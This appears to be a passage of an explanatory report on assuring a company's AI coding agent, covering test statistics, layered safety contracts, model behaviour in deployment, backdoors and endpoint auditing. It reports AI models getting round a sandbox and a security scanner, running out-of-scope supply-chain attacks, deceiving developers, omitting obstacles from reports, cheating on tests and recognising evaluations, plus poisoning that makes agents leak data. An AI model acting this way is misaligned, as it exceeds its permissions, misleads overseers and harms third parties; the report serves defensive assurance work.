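Aviation has the same problem on a much larger scale. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, n hours without failure give only about an even chance of another n if nothing else is known about the system. Demonstrating the failure rate required of critical aircraft systems, about one in a billion per hour, would therefore take around 115,000 years of testing. Manufacturers avoid this by having good reasons, before the tests begin, to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults. With 95% prior confidence that it contains none, n hours without failure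 make another 10n likely.

That prior confidence depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* argues that such understanding is currently hard to get for systems built on machine learning, so developers fall back on random testing and simulated attacks, which give very low confidence. The company can't use the aircraft industry's shortcut, but it can copy another of the industry's practices and start with a small deployment, where less is at stake while it gains experience.

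The 3/n rule also applies only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Fifty tickets run six times each are not 300 independent trials. Old tickets may contain none of the hostile text that an attacker would put in a new one, and a router that fails only under certain conditions can pass all 300 tests. More tests of this kind lower the estimate of P(H | A) but don't change P(not A).

### Assume–guarantee reasoning

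Engineers who build systems from separate components can use assume–guarantee reasoning to record what each component needs from the others. Each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its behaviour. The guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. Two contracts fit together when one component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

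The coding agent's harness might guarantee that every tool call it runs complies with the permission rules. That guarantee doesn't cover whether the model wrote the call. The router would have to guarantee that, and if it has no contract, the chain of guarantees has a known gap at the router.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), applies the method to agents. It attaches a probability to each contract and divides the checks into three layers. Its example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms and brings water. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions, policy and ethics, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The operational layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way.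 The functional layer controls execution from moment to moment, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption of the layer below.

The argument for three layers is based on when information becomes available. The first check uses information that exists before the robot observes anything, the second needs observations of its surroundings, and the third needs information that exists only while the robot moves. A design with fewer layers must either judge something too early or perform the missing check implicitly. This is a good reason to distrust any single filter on an agent's output. The case for exactly three layers is weaker for a coding agent, because the third layer mostly concerns collisions and physical force. A rough equivalent would be to check the task, then the repository and network settings, and then each command as it runs.

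Bensalem and colleagues give the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The union bound allows a failure probability of up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.77. If the operational layer's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.75, this lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

They also offer a tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is an upper limit on safety, but they present it as a lower one. In their example it comes to 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. Anyone who used it as a lower limit would overstate how safe the system is.

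The architecture does not address several of the coding agent's assumptions. It treats the model as fixed, so if the provider replaces the model, the contracts remain but somebody has to estimate all the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that several layers may rely on the same model and so fail together. Using different models only partly solves this, they note, because their training data overlap. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the standard statistical methods do not apply. The company should therefore count whole tickets, not individual commands, when it uses the 3/n rule.

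In the classical version of the method, a component guarantees nothing if its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This requires a way to measure how far a plan is from an acceptable one, and they concede that no such measure yet exists for the meaning of plans that language models write.

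### Whether to put a number on confidence

The bounds above require a probability for each assumption, and for most assumptions nobody has the data to calculate one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors or subject experts supply these probabilities, mostly by judgement. Safety engineers disagree about whether the resulting numbers help.

Critics say that numbers suggest false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious doubts about rubber seals in cold weather but managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. In favor of numbers, they cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Numbers are also useful for deciding how much assurance work a less dangerous system needs.

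In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong), and only then estimate their confidence in the argument that remains. That confidence is separate from the risk that the system fails. An assessor might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and would expect one in twenty such judgements to be wrong.

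Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the numerical step on a small part of a published argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that somebody would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They considered two methods, multiplying the confidence in each component and adding up the doubts, which is the union bound again. Either method required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% confidence in the claim, and a full safety case has many more components. They still found that making the estimates could improve the case. They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but adding up doubts doesn't require it.

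Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both give very low values for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument fits together. When several subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways, as the four claims in Anthropic's reports partly do, confidence in the conclusion should rise as subclaims are added. The newer method uses a different formula for each kind of reasoning step. The main tests are still logical soundness and the search for defeaters.

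An assessor can also count doubts, or "defeaters", without estimating any probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian" probabilities, which give the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified. A score of five out of six is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the unresolved doubt is trivial or serious enough to defeat the conclusion.

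For the coding agent, the numbers seem more useful for setting priorities than for deciding on approval. The company couldn't justify putting the chance of router failure at 1% rather than 0.5% or 3%. But with a claimed risk of 0.0001, the router accounts for most of the bound at any of these values, so the company should spend the next week working on the router before it tests the model further. The sum leaves out any assumption that nobody has written down, however likely it is to fail, and Ord and colleagues observe that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

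## Model behaviour: does the model act in use as it did when assessed

The first assumption in the coding agent's safety case is that the model acts in use as it did when assessed. A provider's statement that its model is trustworthy may not support this assumption, because "trustworthy" covers at least three properties, and good evidence for one can leave the others untested.

A model has harmless aims if it does not pursue goals of its own that would hurt the people it works for. It stays in scope if it does only what its task and permissions allow. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. They are untampered if nobody has deliberately altered them, or poisoned the training data, to produce behaviour the developer did not intend.

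A model can have one of these properties and lack another. An agent that is forbidden to touch the production database might edit it anyway because that is the quickest way to make the login test pass. It would then have left its scope with no aim beyond finishing the ticket. A model with poisoned weights could handle thousands of tickets correctly and then leak a key when a particular phrase appears.

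A model with harmful aims can pursue them without exceeding its permissions. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models acting as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Permission rules would do little to stop a coding agent from making such code changes, because it is allowed to change code. The scenarios were experimental and high-stakes, so they can show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

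| What the company wants to conclude | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| The agent will not secretly weaken the code it writes | Harmless aims and untampered weights |
| The agent will leave other repositories, accounts and servers alone | Staying in scope, which harmful aims or tampering could also undermine |
| No hidden phrase will make the agent leak credentials | Untampered weights |
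| The agent will not delete the wrong branch by mistake | Competence, which none of the three properties provides |

Published ratings tend to cover only part of this table. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model, so a low rating there is not evidence that accidental deletions are unlikely.

### From test results to real tickets

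Carrying a test result over to deployment takes an inference, which a little notation makes easier to check. Let s stand for a kind of situation, such as a short bug fix or a database migration with a missing permission, and let r(s) be the rate at which the model misbehaves in it. If T(s) is the share of tests that present this situation and D(s) is its share of real work, then:

Rate in tests = sum of T(s) × r(s) over all situations

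Rate in use = sum of D(s) × r(s) over all situations

The incident rate in tests matches the rate in use if the tests have the same mix of situations as the work, and if the model behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not it is a test. Suppose 2% of the company's tickets take the agent several hours, and it leaves its scope in 5% of those and never in the others. The rate in use is then 0.02 × 0.05, or one ticket in a thousand. A company with 10,000 tickets a year would have about ten incidents, but there would be none in a trial made up only of short tickets, however many tickets it included.

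Developers partly fill such gaps by arguing from experience with earlier models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. This argument weakens as the differences in capability between models grow. Anthropic gave it less weight for Claude Mythos Preview than it had before, because the gain in capability over Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases.

### Longer tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a gap between assessment and use that arose from how long the model worked. OpenAI had designed the internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it also misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

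In one case, OpenAI told a model working on a public benchmark for training small language models to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission. Earlier models had been less persistent and had given up on submitting.

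In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around it. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Both cases can be explained without assuming a hidden aim. In each, the model was pursuing its task and treated a restriction as an obstacle.

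Longer runs are riskier partly because they contain more chances to fail. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope at each step, independently of the other steps, it would do so in about 2% of 20-step runs and about 63% of 1,000-step runs. The risk in real runs probably grows faster, since OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well as runs grew longer. A series of actions can also add up to something nobody would approve, even though each action looks acceptable.

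OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not necessarily take the same action again.

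Whether an action is "low severity" also depends on where the agent runs. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. That would be a nuisance on a researcher's temporary machine, but it could stop a release on the company's build server.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, which is a short record. More usefully, it found that improvement on the evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI gives no figures for this, but it is some evidence that test results carry over when the tests resemble the work. Results from tests of ordinary length may not carry over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that raising the usual cap on computing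 in agent evaluations changes how capable the agents appear.

### Other tools and other obstacles

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release and compared it with two predecessors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the conditions. The model worked on a security test with a defined scope, in a simulation that touched no live systems. The filters that normally block this kind of cyber activity were off. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on, and AISI counted how often the model completed one against software outside the test's scope.

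GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

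The 29.2% figure is not the chance that a company's coding agent will attack somebody, because the test situation invited offensive action and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block it. The figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. A less skilled model might try as often and fail. But skill is unlikely to explain the figure fully, because AISI found that Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, including deceiving developers with fake identities.

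OpenAI's own tests rank the models the other way round. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, because r(s) can fall in most situations and rise sharply in a few.

Another AISI study, from July, supports the same conclusion. It looked at cheating in cybersecurity tests, meaning shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at nearly the same rate, in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs respectively. But in the supply-chain simulation, one of them never completed an attack and the other did so in about one run in sixteen. AISI has people review the transcripts to find cheating, so such rates can include only what the reviewers caught.

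The company therefore needs results from situations like its own, rather than a general ranking of which models stay in scope best. AISI's simulation resembles the coding agent's work because both involve public packages, although nobody asks the coding agent to attack anything.

In late September OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI gave no failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell. Still, the decision shows that an update to a model customers already use can fail to stay within scope, so customers have no good basis for assuming that a newer version will behave at least as well as the old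 one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to its system card (the safety document published with a release), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For the company, the agent's own summary of a ticket is therefore poor evidence of what happened while the agent worked on it.

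### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in a real task. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have detected that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently. It is hard to tell whether this would raise or lower the figure, since a model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being graded, or act with less restraint because its actions would do no real harm.

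For a clean test record the worrying direction is the first, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognises a fraction q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Out of n tests, only (1 − q) × n then carry any information about its behaviour in real use. The earlier 3/n bound on the failure rate then becomes:

Upper bound ≈ 3 / ((1 − q) × n)

The company's 300 clean tickets gave a bound of about 1%. If the model recognised nine in ten of them, only 30 count and the bound is 10%. (This assumes that the tests it recognises are otherwise no different from the rest.)

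Nobody knows q. Evaluators can count the transcripts in which the model reasons openly about being in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such counts miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing that it has. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi considers already highly aware, sometimes silently. He argues that similar scores from a more aware model mean the developers are losing ground. That seems right at least about the evidence, because the same score is a weaker guide to how a more aware model will act in use.

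Tools make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that explored a copy of the company's issue tracker would also be able to tell that it was in a test, for example because every ticket was closed last spring.

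Some evaluators also test whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, looked for sabotage of safety research, and examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so they lacked one of the main sources of evidence on whether GPT-5 recognised the evaluation.

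Developers can also build tests from real work. The Astra card includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI based on simulated deployment with its employees' Codex traffic. This addresses both recognition and coverage, though the traffic comes from OpenAI's staff and tools. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The timing matters because a model may pass a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

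### Harmful aims and Anthropic's change of rating

Evidence about harmful aims is harder to obtain than evidence about scope, because a model with such aims would have a reason to hide them. Anthropic's ratings show that a developer can become less confident in its safety argument without abandoning it. Two months after the February reports, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the model its best aligned so far, but also more autonomous in use and better at working around restrictions. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

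In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. A news report on Webull adds that Anthropic had observed models taking misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks, a tendency it had already described in April.

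The August argument, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim, divides the risk into three parts. Some misalignment is known. Some is unknown and pervasive, which means that it would show across a broad range of inputs. The rest is unknown and context-dependent, and appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

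Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also considers the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low, but with less confidence. Much of this argument depends on the claim that the models have little ability to act or reason covertly, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

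By this reasoning, the risk is still "very low", but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" out of caution because it had become less sure of the reasoning. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment for very small risk estimates. thezvi agrees with the new rating but not with all of the reasoning behind it. He points out that "the model is confident this is not a test" is itself a context, so context-dependent misalignment may be no less dangerous than the pervasive kind. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble in time, because it found the three intrusions only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

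The change from "very low" to "low" should hardly affect the company's decision, because both ratings concern catastrophic harm from deliberate or misaligned action, not how often an agent will overstep its authority on an ordinary ticket.

### Poisoned weights

Ordinary testing misses tampering for a simpler reason. Someone who tampers with a model can add a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. The test writers don't know the trigger, so in the notation above, T(s) is zero for any s that contains it, even though r(s) may be close to 1.

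*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors in agents that developers train further on records of agents at work. It found that agents were vulnerable through all three routes it tested. An attacker could poison some of the records directly, or plant malicious instructions in web pages and tools that the agent uses while developers collect the records. The developer could also start from a base model that already contains a backdoor and train it further on clean data. Poisoning as little as 2% of the records was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the backdoor's trigger was present. Two guardrail models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, and one defence that examines the weights failed to detect or prevent the malicious behaviour.

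The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the results show what happens once training data is poisoned, but not how easily an attacker could poison a large provider's data. In its April assessment, Anthropic describes measures against data poisoning but says it cannot definitively rule such attacks out. Joint work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that these attacks may be easier than people had believed.

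A company that rents a model cannot inspect its weights, so it has to ask how the provider vets training data and who can change the weights. It should also limit what a triggered agent could reach. Whether the provider actually serves those weights is a separate assumption. If the company trains a model further on its own agent's transcripts, it becomes responsible for vetting some of the training data, because those transcripts contain tickets, web pages and package documentation that outsiders wrote.

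### What the company can test

The company can test scope better than any other property, because it knows its own rules and can see what the agent touched. Its existing trial on old tickets probably measured whether the patches worked. A scope test can use similar tickets with a different pass criterion. Before each run, an engineer lists the repositories, branches, network addresses and commands the ticket needs, and afterwards checks the agent's actions against that list. The check should use records from the machine and the tools, not the agent's summary.

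Most of the failures above began with an obstacle, and easy tickets present few. Some test tickets should therefore be impossible to finish within scope, for example because a permission is missing or the fix belongs in another team's code. The agent should stop and explain why. OpenAI's Slack case suggests adding a ticket where the documentation in the repository contradicts the developer's instruction. AISI's results suggest adding one where the agent asks for permission and gets a vague automatic reply.

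The tests should use the company's actual harness, tool server and time limits, and include some tasks of the maximum length the company intends to allow. They also need an isolated copy of the systems with dummy credentials. In an AISI comparison of two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Isolation makes a test easier to recognise. The company can compensate for this by using fresh, realistic tickets, and by following the trial with a limited live period in which a few developers use the agent on one repository and an engineer reviews every run.

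The company should repeat the assessment whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or extends the time limit. Even a small repeat can catch a serious regression. If a new version left its scope in 29.2% of obstructed tickets, ten independent obstructed tickets would give a 97% chance of seeing this at least once. At 6.3%, about 50 tickets would give a 96% chance. At one in a thousand, a similar chance would require about 3,000 tickets, so a small test set cannot establish that a new version is safe enough for unrestricted use. Where the provider allows it, the company should stay on the old version until the new one has passed, and decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results.

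## Model identity: does the provider serve the model that was assessed

The company's scope tests are evidence about the model that the provider served in the week of the trial. The second assumption in the company's safety case is that the provider still serves the same model, and that the provider's published tests apply to it too. The company has little evidence for this except the model's name.

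### Names that move and names that stay

Some model names are aliases, which the provider points to one version of a model and later to another. Google Cloud's *Model versioning* explains that its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a similar update to chat-latest on 24 June. A safety case that cites an alias can go out of date when the provider updates it, even if the company deploying the agent has changed nothing.

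A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID keeps the same weights and configuration for as long as it exists. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is the undated name gpt-6-astra. A customer whose safety case depends on that name always referring to the same version should ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

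Providers also retire snapshots. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a notice that four dated GPT-5 versions will shut down on 10 December 2026, and asks whether the undated name will keep working. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that a request for a retired model typically returns an error. An error is inconvenient but safe, because the agent stops and somebody has to choose a successor. If the provider instead redirects the old name to a newer model, the agent keeps running, but on a model the company never assessed.

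Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic warns that its internal request routing, safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) and sampling logic can change under the same ID, and its page includes no promise of notice when they do. The standing instructions a provider adds can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for xAI's Grok went live on the social network X.

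A provider can also save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies that host the same model may choose different precisions.

### When another model answers

Fallback is a more abrupt change, because a different model answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors check GPT-5.3-Codex traffic for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. For some later models, OpenAI tells the user that a request needs extra safety checks and offers to retry it on a faster, possibly less capable model.

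Anthropic lets the customer choose whether another model answers when a classifier declines a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the customer gets a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. If the customer named a fallback model in the original request, the service automatically retries with that model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Claude Fable 5, while the documentation for Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, lists only Opus 4.8. The lists evidently change, so the company should read the current one from Anthropic's interface. According to Inspect's documentation, the automatic retry works only on Anthropic's own service and not on the cloud platforms that resell Claude, so moving to another host can change which model answers.

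For the coding agent, fallback matters most on security work. A ticket about a login test is more likely to trigger a cyber classifier than a ticket about fonts, so the fallback model may handle the tickets where a mistake could do serious harm. The company should either run its scope tests on the fallback model too or leave fallback off. If fallback is off, the harness has to check the refusal field, or it could treat a declined request as a finished ticket.

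### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse between August and early September 2025, although nobody intended any change. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the decline to the faults alone.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so later messages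 in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server as the first.

The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English text, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The third fault came from a compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips. An approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, and the symptoms changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

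Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic had every reason to serve the model properly. A company that argued its provider would never swap the model could have been right all summer and still have had an agent that wrote broken code.

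### Testing an endpoint against a reference copy

If a model's weights are public, a customer can check an endpoint (the network address where a provider answers requests for a model) against a copy known to be genuine. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

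1. Choose a set of prompts, say 25, that resemble the work.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to the reference copy and ten times to the endpoint, with the same settings. The answers vary because the model picks tokens partly at random.
3. Score the similarity of every pair of answers. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character, and score pairs from different prompts as zero.
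4. Combine the scores into a distance between the two piles.
5. Find out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let P be the reference and Q the endpoint, and let k be the similarity score. Then:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here E is the average, p and p′ are two independent answers from the reference, and q and q′ are two from the endpoint. If the two sources are the same, a reference answer and an endpoint answer are as similar, on average, as two answers from one source, so the result is zero.

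Suppose a prompt can be answered only "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time while the endpoint returns it 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and one answer from each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

With N answers in each pile, the estimate from real samples is:

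Estimate = (S_PP + S_QQ) / (N × (N − 1)) − 2 × S_PQ / N²

S_PP is the sum of the scores over all ordered pairs of different reference answers. S_QQ is the same sum for the endpoint's answers, and S_PQ is the sum over all pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer.

The distance between two piles of answers will rarely be exactly zero, even if they come from the same model, so step 5 is needed. A permutation test mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new piles and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the sources are the same, the original split is equivalent to another random deal. If only four of the 1,000 deals give a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is about 0.004, and an auditor who accepts a 1% rate of false alarms concludes that the sources differ.

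In simulations, Gao and colleagues changed models in known ways and measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real change. With ten samples per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text). The test was much less able to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights. It detected every swap for an unrelated model, but only about three in four swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

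They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. An endpoint was flagged only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says he shared nothing with the company before publication. The results are too old to guide a choice of provider today, and a flag doesn't reveal the cause, which could just as easily be a wrongly implemented setting as a deliberate attempt to save money.

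### Providers that try to evade the test

The basic test is weaker against a provider that tries to cheat it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues analyse several ways to evade an audit. A dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the real model, or randomly mix answers from the real model and a cheaper one.

Under this formula, mixing makes substitution much harder to detect. If the endpoint uses a substitute for a random fraction ρ of requests, the average features of its answers shift by only ρ times the full difference between the models. Because MMD is a squared distance, it falls to ρ² times its value under a full swap, so a provider that substitutes one answer in ten reduces it to a hundredth. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small ρ as the hard-to-detect and economically relevant case, since the provider saves money while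 most answers stay genuine.

*API-TAIL* also points to the opposite error. Honest providers choose their own temperature (which controls how random the answers are), standing instructions and serving software, often without documenting them, and a test against a single reference deployment can mistake any of these for a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured this error in its own audit for gateways. The audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort. A company that changes the effort setting should therefore collect new reference answers before it accuses anyone of substitution.

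The most striking evidence from live services concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends prepared questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. At two of the services, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

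On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Those two models differ by eleven percentage points on competition mathematics but by less than two on a benchmark of advanced science questions, so a customer who tested only the science questions could easily have missed the difference. Scores for harmful answers were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official model's, so a safety test run through a reseller could make the official model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

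The team also checked its tools on six endpoints it had built itself. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. The corresponding error rates for the MMD test were about 5% and 19%. These rates are too low to explain eleven mismatches in 24, but they are high enough that one failed test of one endpoint proves little. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about the operators' intent or about the 14 services they didn't test in depth. Their findings also have little bearing on a company that buys from the provider directly, as the coding agent's company does.

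### Closed models

A company whose provider keeps the weights private has no reference copy of the model to compare with the one it is served. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods assume access that customers of hosted services don't have, and instead uses the reasoning summaries that these services show.

The usual substitute for a reference copy is an earlier set of answers from the same endpoint. Comparing new answers with these can show that something has changed, but it can't show that the endpoint was serving the assessed model to begin with. An outside evaluator could partly address this by recording answers to a set of prompts during its assessment and later sending the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts. The evaluator would have to keep the prompts private so that a provider couldn't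 prepare for them.

Detecting a change in a model now takes very few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used the token probabilities that some providers return and needed only one output token per request. Its test could detect a single step of further training. Many endpoints don't return probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* instead looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a tied prompt it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

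The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days in this way and found lasting changes at eight. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

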